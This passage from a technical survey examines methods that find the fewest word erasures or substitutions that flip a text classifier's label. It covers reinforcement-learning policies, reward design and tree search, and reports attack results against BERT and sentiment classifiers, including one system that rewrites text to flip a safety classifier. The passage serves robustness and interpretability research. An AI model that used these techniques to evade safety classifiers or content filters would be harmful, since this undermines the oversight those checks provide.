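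J always rises with the first two probabilities and falls with the other two, so the exact gradient points towards the minimum flip from every starting point. J reaches its highest value, 1/2, when the policy always erases "great" and "superb" and nothing else. One step of size 10 along the average gradient raises J from 0.052 to about 0.075.

The policy samples whole sets of words, so "great" and "superb" share the credit when it erases them together. Testing words one at a time misses this pair. But the policy first has to sample both words in the same trial. If each had an erasure probability of 0.01, at most one trial in 10,000 would earn a reward.

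Starting with a 1/2 probability of erasing each word works less well on longer texts. The policy at first erases about 60 words from a 120-word review, so the reward is only about 0.017 even when the label flips. Erasing that many words doesn't reliably flip the label either. Pham and colleagues found that deleting about half the words lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy by 16.4 points from 87.8%, while deleting one word lowered it by 3.5 points.

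Some texts also have several minimum flips, and then deciding on each word separately can erase too many words or too few. Suppose that erasing either of two words is enough to flip a label, and that the victim's vectors for the two are so similar that the policy gives both the same probability p of being erased. If the policy samples the two decisions separately, its expected reward is 2p − 1.5p², which peaks at 2/3 when p is 2/3. It then erases both words in 4 of 9 trials and neither in 1 of 9. A method that always erased exactly one of the two words would earn a reward of 1 every time.

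### What the contiguity penalty does to the minimum

The penalty does not affect which flip is better in the example as given, because "great" and "superb" are adjacent. Both flips therefore consist of one block of erased words followed by one block of kept words, so each has a penalty of γ.

The order matters if the review instead runs "great", "funny", "superb", "slow". The toy classifier ignores word order, so its scores stay the same. But erasing only "great" and "superb" now leaves "funny" standing between two gaps, and the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 has three switches. Erasing "funny" as well gives 1, 1, 1, 0, which has one. The final rewards depend on γ as follows:

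| Erased words | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {great, superb} | **0.350** | 0.200 | −0.700 |
| {great, funny, superb} | 0.283 | **0.233** | −0.067 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | **0** |

For γ below 1/12, the best choice is the minimum flip. Between 1/12 and 1/3, it is the three-word flip, even though restoring "funny" would leave the label negative. Above 1/3, the penalty outweighs any possible reward, so it is best to leave the text unchanged.

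The last case is a serious possibility in long reviews. Erasing a phrase from the middle of a sentence incurs a penalty of 2γ, so a 20-word phrase that flips the label is worth erasing only if γ is below 0.025. Li and colleagues don't report the value of γ, so we don't know how strong this effect was in their experiment.

The penalty suits their aim of studying phrases, since a person may learn more from a complete phrase than from two scattered adjectives. But with the penalty, the policy no longer minimises the number of erased words, even in theory, and it does not guarantee that every erased word is needed. The three-word flip in the table would fail the test used in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), which masks words in the prompts of language models and accepts a set of words as an explanation only if no smaller subset would also work.

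### The hotel-review experiment

Li and colleagues collected about 870,000 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, in which guests rated aspects of their stay from 1 to 5. They chose four of these aspects: value, rooms, service and location. A review often praises one aspect and complains about another, so they could see whether a classifier's rating for the rooms, for example, depended on the words about the rooms.

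However, the ratings of different aspects are strongly correlated, so a classifier could predict the room rating fairly well from the guest's general mood. To make this shortcut less effective, Li and colleagues selected for each aspect the 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from the average of the others.

They trained two kinds of neural classifier to predict the five possible ratings. One was a plain Bi-LSTM. The other was a memory network, which uses attention to give more weight to some words and sentences than to others. Their accuracies, with those of two simpler classifiers for comparison, were:

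| Classifier | Service | Location | Rooms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | 37.5% | 51.4% | 29.8% | 30.5% |
| Memory network | 43.2% | 54.0% | 39.4% | 38.0% |
| Support vector machine, single words | 40.1% | 53.8% | 42.0% | 39.0% |
| Support vector machine, word pairs | 43.2% | 53.1% | 41.1% | 46.1% |

These classifiers are weak. The Bi-LSTM gave the wrong rating for rooms about 70% of the time, and both support vector machines, which are much simpler models, beat it on every aspect. The memory network did better but still trailed both support vector machines on rooms and value. So the erased words explain the outputs of classifiers that were often wrong. The results are therefore a poor guide to how a good classifier would behave, though this is not a flaw in the method, which is meant partly for analysing errors.

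Any change of label on the five-point scale counts as a flip, so erasing a word that moves a rating from 4 to 3 earns the same reward as erasing one that moves it from 5 to 1. The erased words may therefore show only what separates two neighbouring ratings.

The results are sample reviews with the erased words marked. Li and colleagues report that the policy picked out phrases that expressed an opinion on the aspect in question. When the victim was the Bi-LSTM, the policy had to erase more words than with the memory network, and it sometimes removed passages about other aspects or about the stay as a whole. They conclude that the memory network is the better sentiment model, since the policy works from the victim's own vectors and gave clearer explanations with the memory network.

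The memory network's higher accuracy fits this conclusion, but the samples may have another explanation. If the Bi-LSTM's vectors contain less useful information, the policy that depends on them will be worse at finding small sets of words whose removal flips the prediction. The larger erasures may therefore result from a weaker search and reveal little about the minimum number of words that must be erased to flip the Bi-LSTM's prediction. And if that minimum really were larger for the Bi-LSTM, it would be the more stable of the two classifiers by the usual measure of robustness.

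These possibilities are harder to separate because the paper reports no numbers for the policy. It doesn't give how often the policy flipped the label, how many words it erased on average, or how many queries it used. It also doesn't compare the policy with any other search, even the obvious one, which is to erase words in order of their single-word scores. Without such a comparison, readers can't tell from the samples whether a flip that took five erased words was the smallest possible or whether erasing two would have been enough.

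Random erasure of the same number of words would have been another useful control. *J-Miner* (2026), which extracts simple rules from classifiers built on a language model, includes this control. Deleting the words flagged by a rule moved a sentiment classifier's output in the predicted direction in 55.6% of cases, while deleting equally many random words did so in 46.8%. This gap is smaller than a few well-chosen samples might suggest. The experiment also measured shifts in the output, which may be too small to flip the label.

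The policy needs the victim's internal vectors, so it can't be used on a classifier that returns only labels or confidences. A policy trained on one victim's vectors is also of little use for another, so covering two kinds of classifier and four aspects would take eight training runs. Once trained, though, a policy takes little compute to use, since it needs only one pass through the victim to obtain the vectors and a second to check whether the label has changed.

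### Explaining a decision or attacking a classifier

Li and colleagues note that their method is close to the generation of adversarial examples, because both look for a minimal change that alters the output. They say their method differs in that it aims to explain a decision rather than expose a flaw, and in the kind of change it makes. Attacks on images make continuous changes to pixel values. Doing this to word vectors could destroy the text, so they remove whole words instead.

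A later survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), treats the method as an attack on language systems rather than a way to explain them. It describes the aim as fooling a sentiment classifier and criticises the method because people can easily recognise the changes. This is a serious defect in an attack, because a reader who notices missing words will be suspicious, but an explanation does not need to hide what was erased.

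*Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020), a review of methods for explaining neural networks that process sequences, treats the work as a contribution to explanation. But nearly all of its account covers scores for the importance of single parts of the representation, such as one dimension of the word vectors, and one sentence mentions the reinforcement learning.

A policy meant to explain a classifier's decision gives a weaker explanation when it erases more words than it needs to flip that decision, because large erasures are less trustworthy than small ones.

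### How often this kind of training finds the optimum

The closest thing to a test of the claim that the method finds the smallest set of words to erase comes from a related problem. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, compared REINFORCE with an exact search for the fewest words that a sentiment classifier needs to keep in order to give roughly the same output. This is the reverse of finding a flip, but both problems involve searching over subsets of words.

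Exact search is slow because a sentence of 25 words has over 33 million subsets. De Cao and colleagues therefore used a small recurrent network as the classifier and only sentences of up to 25 words, which made up 54% of their data. REINFORCE found an optimal subset for 8.8% of the sentences. Its answers were often close to the exact solutions, with an average word-level F1 score of 73.6 out of 100. It kept 33.1% of the words.

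DiffMask reached an optimum for 32.7% of the sentences, with an F1 score of 80.8, and kept 30.6% of the words. During training, each word's mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and exactly 0 and exactly 1 each have positive probability. A small change in the mask then causes a small change in the victim's output, so the gradient can pass through the victim to the mask. This lets DiffMask learn how each word's mask affects the output, while REINFORCE learns only from the reward of each complete sample.

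DiffMask also handles the trade-off between size and success differently. It minimises the number of kept words subject to a limit on how far the output may drift, and a multiplier on this limit grows while the drift exceeds it. A policy trained to flip the classifier could use the same method, which should remove the incentive to leave difficult reviews unflipped, because the penalty for failing to flip them would keep rising.

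The 8.8% can't be carried over directly to the hotel reviews. De Cao and colleagues made the test easier for REINFORCE by fitting separate parameters to each sentence, while the erasure policy has to use a single set of parameters for all reviews, which are several times longer. But keeping a third of a sentence may be a harder target than erasing one or two words. The test does show that likelihood-ratio training can miss the optimum in most cases even on short sentences. The size of a policy's erased set is therefore only an upper bound on the minimum flip, unless an independent search confirms it.

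### Why the smallest set may explain less

De Cao and colleagues also argue that the exact optimum can be a misleading explanation. They trained a network to decide whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s, which it did with over 99% accuracy. Exact search for the fewest digits that preserve the answer returned a single 8, but the network must have counted all the 8s and 1s to be right so consistently. Being able to drop an input doesn't show that the network ignored it, a problem they call *hindsight bias*.

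Minimum flips have a similar weakness. If the sequence contains five 8s and three 1s, erasing any two of the 8s makes the counts equal and flips the answer. Each of the ten possible pairs is a minimum flip, and each leaves out the other three 8s and the three 1s, which the network also counted. A minimum flip correctly measures the distance to a different answer, but it doesn't identify everything the network used.

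Sharing one set of parameters across many texts can reduce the problem. For a question about where a football team practised, exact search kept little more than the answer and discarded even the question. DiffMask did much the same when fitted to that one example. When De Cao and colleagues instead trained it on the whole dataset to predict masks from the victim's internal vectors, it also kept the words of the question, the verb "practice" and the other places that might have been the answer.

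The policy for the hotel reviews likewise works from the victim's vectors and shares its parameters across texts. As a result, it is probably worse at finding the minimum for any particular review, because it can't exploit every peculiarity of the victim on that text. This may be an advantage when the goal is an explanation, but it is a source of error when the goal is to measure robustness.

### Other ways of learning what to erase

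More recent work still trains a network once and applies it to many inputs, but often without reinforcement learning. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) trains an explainer network that outputs a number for each word and multiplies the word's embedding vector by it. This is differentiable, so it doesn't need REINFORCE. But a word multiplied by 0.4 is only partly erased, so one has to round the numbers to 0 or 1 before counting the changed words. Fully erasing a word turns its embedding into a zero vector, which is open to the objection that Kim and colleagues raised.

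*Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples* (2024) uses supervised learning. Its network takes an original review and a copy with selected words removed, and predicts whether the removal will make the classifier mislabel the review. Failed erasures are useful training examples for this network, whereas the 1/|D| reward gives them all zero. But the network only evaluates erasures, so it still needs a search to propose them.

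Reinforcement learning is still used for other kinds of data. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) trains a policy to alter a series of measurements so that a classifier assigns it a chosen label. Once trained, the policy can do this without a new optimisation for every series. It acts on a compressed representation of the series, and a second network, the critic, estimates the value of its changes. A separate term in the training loss limits how far the altered series may move from the original. These changes are continuous, so their size is measured as a distance, which can't be compared with a count of erased words.

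Soon after the hotel-review experiment, *BIBI System Description* (Li, Cohn and Baldwin, 2017) introduced a policy for erasing words that doesn't need the victim's internal vectors. Li, Cohn and Baldwin built it for a competition in which some teams submitted sentiment classifiers and others tried to break them. The policy goes through a sentence one token at a time, removing or keeping each one, and uses the shortened sentence as context for the next decision. They trained it by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each available action.

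Their graded reward is the rise in the victim's loss after the removals, minus a penalty for the number of tokens removed. The loss is higher when the victim is less confident in the correct label. In the four-word example, with the negative logarithm of that confidence as the loss, erasing "funny" alone raises the loss by 0.15, and erasing "great" and "superb" together raises it by 0.67. The policy can thus learn from changes that don't flip the classifier's prediction. But erasing only "great" or only "superb" doesn't raise the loss, so a graded reward first steers the policy toward "funny", which isn't part of the minimum flip.

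The size of the penalty, which Li, Cohn and Baldwin set to 2, again determines the outcome. If that penalty applies to each removed token, removing one increases the reward only when the victim's confidence in the correct label falls to less than about a seventh of its former value. In the four-word example, the best choice would be to remove nothing.

In the competition, the removals only marked the tokens to change. A second step replaced them with WordNet synonyms or other substitutes, and people corrected the grammar and discarded sentences with a doubtful label. Of 521 test sentences, 42 yielded a pair good enough to submit. The classifier used to train the policy got at least one sentence wrong in 39.3% of these pairs. For the other five classifiers listed, the rate was between 20.2% and 27.4%. Li, Cohn and Baldwin write that they can't really call the automatic approach a success.

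## Policies trained to substitute words

A policy that substitutes words has to choose both a position and a replacement, so it has far more options than an erasure policy, which makes one yes-or-no decision per word. If the replacement can be any of the 30,522 tokens (words and pieces of words) in BERT's vocabulary, a 20-word text has about 610,000 possible first changes.

If the reward depended only on the flip, the policy could learn to replace "superb" with "terrible" in every positive review, and the victim classifier's new label would be correct. Designers therefore usually reward similarity to the original text or require a minimum level of it. But a policy that maximises similarity may miss the flip that needs the fewest word changes, because two mild substitutions can leave a text closer to the original than one strong substitution, as in the four-word example.

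### Rewriting the whole text

A policy can rewrite the whole text instead of explicitly choosing which positions to change. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, trained an encoder-decoder to do this. The encoder turns the original text into vectors, and the decoder uses them to write a new text one word at a time. A second decoder can spell a word letter by letter, which allows misspellings. The system has access to the victim's confidences but not its internal vectors.

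The policy first learned to paraphrase from 5 million pairs of texts, with random letter changes in up to 10% of the words. Part of the encoder then learned to imitate the victim's predictions, which helped the policy locate the words that mattered. Finally, during reinforcement learning, the policy wrote two versions of each text, one by sampling and one by always choosing the most probable next word. The likelihood-ratio update used the second version's reward as the baseline, so it made the sampled version more probable only if that version's reward was higher.

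The reward was

r = R_A + 0.5 R_S + 0.25 R_L,

where R_A is 1 minus the victim's confidence in the correct label, R_S is similarity of meaning and R_L is similarity of spelling. Two separately trained networks estimate R_S and R_L, the latter by approximating edit distance.

R_L is meant to minimize the changes, but its low weight gives it little influence. If it runs from 0 to 1, it can add at most 0.25 to the reward. With two labels, lowering the confidence in the original label from 0.45 to 0.05 adds 0.4, even though the label has already flipped at 0.45. The policy can therefore get a higher reward by continuing to alter a text after the flip. R_L also measures changed letters, so several small misspellings can lower the reward less than one new word does.

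The attack reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network on film reviews from 89.95% to 18.5%, a relative fall of 79%. The same policy caused a fall of only 38% before reinforcement learning, and DeepWordBug, which misspells important words, caused a fall of 69%. In a sample of texts that fooled the classifier, 94.6% of the annotators' labels matched the original. But Vijayaraghavan and Roy don't report how many words the policy changed, so we can't tell whether R_L had the intended effect.

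More recent systems start from a pretrained language model. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) uses REINFORCE to train T5, a model that converts one text into another. The reward is the drop in the victim classifier's confidence, up to a maximum, but a paraphrase that violates any constraint gets a reward of zero. A paraphrase must have a sentence similarity of at least 0.8 to the original text, acceptable grammar, no likely contradiction of the original, and a length within 30 characters of the original's. Training also penalizes the policy for drifting from the original paraphraser.

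Roth and colleagues also had to ban adding phrases such as "however" at the beginning or end of a text, because the policy could use them to soften any sentence. Even so, one successful attack they show met every constraint while cutting "EUR 59.9 million" to "EUR 59", a large change of meaning in a financial report.

*ReinforceBug* (2021) applies some constraints earlier, by hiding invalid actions from the policy before it chooses. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) rewards a paraphraser for lowering the classifier's confidence and for writing a text that implies the original and follows from it. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (2025) describes a language model that earns a reward only if its rewritten text flips a safety classifier's label. Counting changed words is awkward for paraphrases, because they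 may not line up with the original word by word.

*CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), which uses language models to rewrite claims that a misinformation detector checks, avoids reinforcement learning for two main reasons. The algorithms need frequent, informative rewards, and every training iteration needs a query, which is expensive when a commercial service charges for each one. The first objection is strongest when the victim returns only labels, since confidences give a graded reward for every attempt. The second depends on how many queries training takes, which can be few for a policy that only has to handle one text.

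### Learning on a single text

Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, start a new policy for each text. The policy consists of each word's probability of being replaced and the probability of choosing each candidate substitute for that word. At first, all words are equally likely to be replaced, and all candidates for a given word are equally likely to be chosen.

In each round, the policy draws a quarter of the words and one substitute for each. It makes the substitutions one at a time and queries the victim classifier after each. If the label flips, the attack stops and returns the altered text. If the round fails, each substitution gets a reward equal to the total drop in confidence from the original text up to that point. A likelihood-ratio update then adjusts the policy's probabilities, multiplying later rewards by 0.4 for every step of delay. The next round starts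 from the original text.

Because the attack ends at the first flip, the policy only ever learns from rounds that failed. It never gets the chance to learn that one flip is smaller than another. In the four-word example, suppose that "great", "superb" and "funny" have the single substitutes "fine", "solid" and "dire", that "slow" has none, and that the limit is two words. The first round then always succeeds:

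| Substitutions, in order | Probability | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| funny → dire | 1/3 | 1 |
| great → fine and superb → solid, in either order | 1/3 | 2 |
| great → fine or superb → solid, then funny → dire | 1/3 | 2 |

In only a third of cases, the attack finds the fewest word changes that flip the label. In another third, the first substitution is unnecessary because "dire" would have flipped the label without it.

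The strength of the method is its low query count. Zang and colleagues paired it with the candidate substitutes of three existing attacks, so that each comparison used the same source of candidates. The average numbers of queries were:

| Source of substitutes | Search | Film reviews | News | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | genetic algorithm | 365.7 | 639.7 | 228.4 |
| Embedding | learned policy | 84.0 | 77.7 | 48.1 |
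| WordNet | greedy search | 101.2 | 173.0 | 85.6 |
| WordNet | learned policy | 92.5 | 153.2 | 47.5 |
| Sememes | particle swarm | 177.9 | 212.2 | 71.8 |
| Sememes | learned policy | 80.9 | 92.8 | 38.6 |

The policy also had higher success rates than the other searches. It used far fewer queries than the two population searches, but only about 9% fewer than greedy search on film reviews and 11% fewer on news.

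A second version works when the victim returns only labels. Every failed substitution then earns −1, so these rewards don't indicate which words matter. To give the policy a better start, Zang and colleagues first trained it on a stand-in victim whose confidences they could see. This pretraining required a policy that could transfer to new texts, so a small network on top of BERT predicts which positions to change, and each vocabulary word has one set of substitute probabilities for all texts. With embedding substitutes, the label-only version needed an average of 69.8 queries on film reviews, fewer than the version with confidences, but this count excludes queries to the stand-in.

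*PivotAttack* (2026) also learns about each text separately and from labels alone. It uses a multi-armed bandit, a method that divides its trials between options that have done well and options it has seldom tried. The bandit searches for pivot words, which keep the label the same even when the other words change. The attack then replaces the pivot words with synonyms.

### Choosing each word after seeing the last change

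Zang and colleagues' policy draws all its words for a round in advance, but in *Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), each choice depends on the text after the previous substitution. A network built on a masked language model uses the current text to pick the next word to change. The attack then tries up to 50 synonyms for that word and keeps the one with the highest reward. The attack needs the victim model's confidence scores but not its gradients.

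The reward is 1 for a flip and −1 for a failed attack. For each earlier substitution, it is the resulting drop in the classifier's confidence. Every step also has penalties for lost fluency and similarity. REINFORCE trains only the choice of position. A reward at step t is multiplied by 0.9^t, so delaying the flip by one step reduces the final reward by about 10%.

Rewards for lowering the confidence along the way can outweigh this discount, so a policy can earn more by changing more words. Ignoring penalties, a flip at the first step gives a total reward of 0.9. If the first substitution lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 and the second flips the label, the total is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.81 = 1.08. The two-word flip gives a higher total whenever the first substitution lowers the confidence by more than 0.1.

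The attack still changed fewer words than most of its competitors. On short movie reviews, it flipped 85.6% of BERT's predictions and changed 12.3% of the words. BERT-Attack, which takes substitutes from a masked language model, flipped 83.2% and changed 12.8%, and TextFooler flipped 80.5% and changed 15.8%. In a separate test by Fang and colleagues, training the policy raised the success rate from 27.8% to 66.5% on these reviews and from 56.1% to 89.3% on longer ones. Much of what a policy learned from the short reviews alone carried over to the longer ones, where it flipped 88.2% of predictions.

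### Training only the top layer

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on BERT's ability to predict missing words. BERT's top layer converts the vector for a hidden token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues train only this layer, about 0.6 million of 109.5 million parameters. Most of the trained parameters are in a single 768 × 768 matrix. The attack needs the victim classifier's confidences but not its gradients or internal vectors.

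In each training step, the attacker masks three randomly chosen tokens in a text and samples a replacement for each from the top layer's probabilities. The victim classifies the altered text, and the change in its confidence determines the reward. A likelihood-ratio update then uses the reward to make the sampled tokens more or less probable in that context.

Since the positions are random during reinforcement learning, the policy learns only which words to substitute. To choose the positions in a new text, the attack removes each token in turn and selects the three whose removal most lowers the classifier's confidence in the true label. It then takes the 40 most probable replacements for each position and tries them greedily, keeping those that lower the confidence most, until the label flips or the queries run out. Because the ranking removes only one token at a time, it can miss words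 such as "great" and "superb" when the confidence drops only if both are removed.

### Three ways to score the same drop

Write C for the victim's confidence in the true label before the change and C′ for its confidence afterwards. Chen and colleagues define three rewards: the raw drop C − C′, the sigmoid (logistic function) of the drop, and the drop multiplied by the original confidence, C(C − C′). For a drop from 0.9 to 0.6, the rewards are

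- 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3;
- 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)) ≈ 0.574;
- 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

Other changes show how the rewards differ:

| Confidence before and after | Raw drop | Sigmoid of the drop | Weighted drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.574 | 0.270 |
| 0.6 → 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.574 | 0.180 |
| 0.6 → 0.6 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 → 0.9 | −0.300 | 0.426 | −0.180 |

If the victim's confidence in the original label is 0.6, the label always stays the same. On a three-label task, a confidence of 0.3 always means a flip, because the other two labels share 0.7 and one of them must have at least 0.35. The raw drop and its sigmoid therefore give the same reward to a near miss and a success, and the weighted drop gives more to the near miss. The weighting is meant to emphasise texts on which the victim is very confident, but it gives less weight to texts that are easy to flip.

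A drop can only lie between −1 and 1, so the sigmoid, which was meant to limit the influence of extreme values, always gives a reward between 0.27 and 0.73. The reward is positive even when the victim becomes more confident in the true label. Chen and colleagues' update subtracts no baseline, so a single bad sample still makes its tokens more probable. Over many samples the better tokens gain more, but individual updates are noisier than they need to be.

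The full reward is a weighted average,

r = α · r_adv + (1 − α) · r_sem,

where r_adv is one of the three rewards above and r_sem is the similarity according to the Universal Sentence Encoder. For the classification experiments, Chen and colleagues chose the raw drop and α = 1, which removes similarity from the reward altogether. They saw no notable gain from tuning the settings. On a separate task with generative models, they tried 99 combinations of reward, α and number of positions, and none of the three rewards was consistently better.

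### What the training added

The attacks targeted BERT classifiers for SNLI and for MNLI, a similar dataset drawn from more kinds of text. The classifiers predict whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attacks changed only the hypothesis. MNLI has two test sets, one with the same kinds of text as the training data (matched) and one with other kinds (mismatched).

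| Test set | Attack | Accuracy after attack | Queries | Similarity | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RL-ATTACK | 2.03% | 13 | 0.65 | 5.1% |
| SNLI | same, untrained | 5.73% | 18 | 0.60 | 6.0% |
| SNLI | TextFooler | 4.00% | 60 | 0.45 | 18.5% |
| SNLI | BERT-Attack | 5.73% | 16 | 0.40 | 12.4% |
| MNLI matched | RL-ATTACK | 0.90% | 15 | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| MNLI matched | same, untrained | 3.00% | 14 | 0.58 | 4.5% |
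| MNLI matched | TextFooler | 9.60% | 78 | 0.57 | 15.2% |
| MNLI matched | BERT-Attack | 7.90% | 19 | 0.55 | 8.8% |
| MNLI mismatched | RL-ATTACK | 0.80% | 16 | 0.73 | 3.0% |
| MNLI mismatched | same, untrained | 2.10% | 32 | 0.63 | 4.2% |
| MNLI mismatched | TextFooler | 8.3% | 86 | 0.58 | 14.6% |
| MNLI mismatched | BERT-Attack | 7.00% | 24 | 0.53 | 4.6% |

The untrained version is the most informative comparison, because it uses the same search with BERT's original top layer. It already reduced the victim's accuracy to 5.73% or less, so most of the attack's strength did not come from reinforcement learning. Training lowered accuracy by another 1.3 to 3.7 points and raised the similarity, even though the reward did not include similarity.

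RL-ATTACK probably owes much of that strength to being able to use any token, while TextFooler has to use close synonyms. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, RL-ATTACK replaces a full stop with the letter "g", which turns the last word into "peopleg". They acknowledge that the attack has no explicit grammar constraint, and they report no human check of the labels. The missing label check matters for sentence pairs, where replacing "outdoors" with "indoors" can turn a true conclusion into a contradiction.

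The percentages of changed tokens may also not be comparable. One changed token is 5.1% of about 20 tokens, but hypotheses are usually much shorter. The hypothesis in the "peopleg" example has eight words, so a single change affects an eighth of it. Chen and colleagues may have divided by the length of both sentences. If the figures for TextFooler refer to the hypothesis alone, the gap between 5.1% and 18.5% exaggerates the difference.

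Four attacks that use only the classifier's output labels cut its accuracy on SNLI to 1.30%, lower than RL-ATTACK did, but they used 1,000 queries each. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) describes one of the four, SSPAttack, as first finding any flip and then restoring the words that didn't need to change. All four produced the same accuracy on each test set, probably because they share the first step and differ in how they improve the flip.

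### What keeps the number of changes small

| System | Number of changes in the reward | Limits on the search | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijayaraghavan and Roy | similarity of spelling, weight 0.25 | none reported | weight 0.5 in the reward |
| Zang and colleagues | none | 25% of words; stops at first flip | only through the choice of candidates |
| Fang and colleagues | none, apart from the discount | stops at first flip | weight 0.2 in the reward |
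| Roth and colleagues | none | length within 30 characters | minimum of 0.8 |
| RL-ATTACK | none | three tokens; stops at first flip | weight 0 in the final setting |

None of these rewards takes into account how many words were changed. When the policies flip a classifier with few changes, it is mostly because of the limits and the early stop. RL-ATTACK can change at most three tokens, but its policy gets the same reward for a given drop in confidence whether it replaced one token or three. Stopping at the first flip prevents further changes but doesn't undo earlier unnecessary ones.

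A reward could include the number of changes directly. *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026) does this for classifiers whose inputs are features instead of words. A flip earns 10, minus penalties for the number of changed features and the distance from the original. If the first penalty is a fixed amount per change, leaving out an unnecessary change raises the reward by the same amount whether the flip takes two changes or eleven. Under Li and colleagues' 1/|D| reward for erasure, that increase becomes very small as the number of erased words grows.

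A large distance penalty can still favor changing more words. Suppose this reward deducts 1 per changed word and λ times the total embedding distance. In the four-word example, replacing "funny" with "dire" earns 10 − 1 − 1.5λ, and making the two milder substitutions earns 10 − 2 − 0.9λ. The policy should choose the one-word flip only if λ is less than 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

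## Monte Carlo tree search over word substitutions

Reinforcement learning needs a carefully tuned reward to keep the number of changed words small. A search tree can track this number by depth instead, if each step down the tree changes one more word. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows such a tree separately for each text. It needs no training and uses the victim classifier's confidences to decide which part of the tree to grow next.

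### How Monte Carlo tree search works

In the board game Go, there are far too many sequences of moves for a computer to follow them all to the end. A program that uses MCTS samples them instead. It plays many games from the current position, choosing moves at random or by a quick rule, and records how well each first move did. It then spends more of its time on the moves with good records. Each round has four steps:

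1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position that it has not yet explored.
2. Expansion: it adds one or more positions that a single move can reach from there.
3. Simulation: it plays on from a new position and notes the result.
4. Backpropagation: it adds this result to the record of every position on the path back to the top. (The training of neural networks has a step with the same name, but the two are unrelated.)

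A good move may lose its first two simulated games, and a selection step that always follows the best average so far would never try it again. The usual remedy is a rule called UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), which adds a bonus to each branch's average result. The bonus is larger for branches with few visits.

One can treat the search for a flip as a single-player game in which each move changes a word and the player wins when the label changes. Unfinished positions are easier to evaluate in this game than in Go, because the victim classifier returns a confidence score after every change.

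### A tree of word positions

In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied MCTS to word substitution. They looked for flips close to the original text in the embedding space, since the distance to any flip is an upper limit on the maximal safe radius.

The root of the tree is the unchanged text. Every other vertex stands for a set of word positions to change, without specifying the new words. In a review that begins "the movie", one vertex stands for all the ways to replace "the", and a vertex below it stands for all the ways to replace both words. The depth of a vertex is therefore the number of words changed.

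The algorithm picks a leaf, a vertex with no children yet, and gives it one child for each word position not already in the leaf's set. For each child, it draws 1,000 combinations of replacement words and queries the victim on each resulting text. It saves every flip and scores the child by the largest drop in the victim's confidence in the original label. It then updates the records of the expanded vertex and the vertices above it, and picks another leaf.

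The search stops when it meets a preset condition, such as having explored a fixed fraction of the tree, and returns all the flips it has found. The shallowest of these has the fewest word changes, but it may not be a minimum flip, because the search doesn't finish one depth before it starts on the next.

### Choosing which vertex to expand

The leaf to expand is the one with the highest value of

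Q(v)/N(v) + α √(2 ln N(v′) / N(v)).

Here v is the leaf, v′ is its parent, N is the number of visits to a vertex, and Q is the recorded drop in confidence. The weight α determines how much the search explores, and La Malfa and colleagues set it to 0.5.

In standard UCT, the first term is an average over simulations. La Malfa and colleagues tried the average drop and found it a poor guide, because averaging hides one effective substitution among many useless ones. If one substitute in 1,000 lowers the confidence by 0.6 and the others do nothing, the average drop is 0.0006 and the largest is 0.6. They report that using the largest drop worked slightly better. It also suits the task, since only one substitute has to work for a flip.

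Their pseudocode also departs from standard UCT by comparing all the leaves of the tree at once, instead of walking down from the root one choice at a time. If a vertex counts as visited once when the search first tests it, then N(v) is 1 for every leaf, so leaves with the same parent get the same bonus and the search chooses between them only by the drop in confidence. The bonus matters when the leaves have different parents, for example when the search has to choose between adding a third word to a promising pair and going back to a single word that it has not yet combined with any other.

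### Drawing the replacement words

Replacements come from the nearest neighbours of a word in the embedding. La Malfa and colleagues limited their number to 1,000 or 10,000 per word. The search can draw from these neighbours at random or with a preference for the closer ones. In the second case, the probability of replacing w with w′ is

(1/(|U| − 1)) · (1 − d(w, w′)/S),

where U is the set of neighbours, |U| is its size, d is the distance, and S is the sum of the distances from w to all the words in U. With two neighbours at distances 1 and 3, the closer one has a probability of 3/4. With 1,000 neighbours, however, the preference almost vanishes. A neighbour at twice the average distance is only 0.2% less likely than one at no distance at all.

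A list of 1,000 neighbours includes many words that aren't synonyms, and it can include opposites when the embedding is GloVe, which is built from the contexts in which words occur. La Malfa and colleagues therefore tag each word with its part of speech and discard replacements that would break the syntax. They apply this filter after the search has found the replacements, so a substitute that is later rejected can still produce the largest drop and steer the search towards its position.

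The filter doesn't protect the meaning, since "good" and "bad" are both adjectives. It doesn't ensure correct grammar either. TextFooler also required matching parts of speech, but when Morris and colleagues re-evaluated it and one other synonym attack, they found that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors.

### Tree search on the four-word example

The toy review of "great", "superb", "funny" and "slow" shows how the selection rule behaves. Suppose erasure is the only permitted change, so each vertex stands for a single text and one query replaces the 1,000 samples. Suppose also that the root's count is 4 after the search has tested its four children, and that each later expansion adds one visit to the expanded vertex and to those above it.

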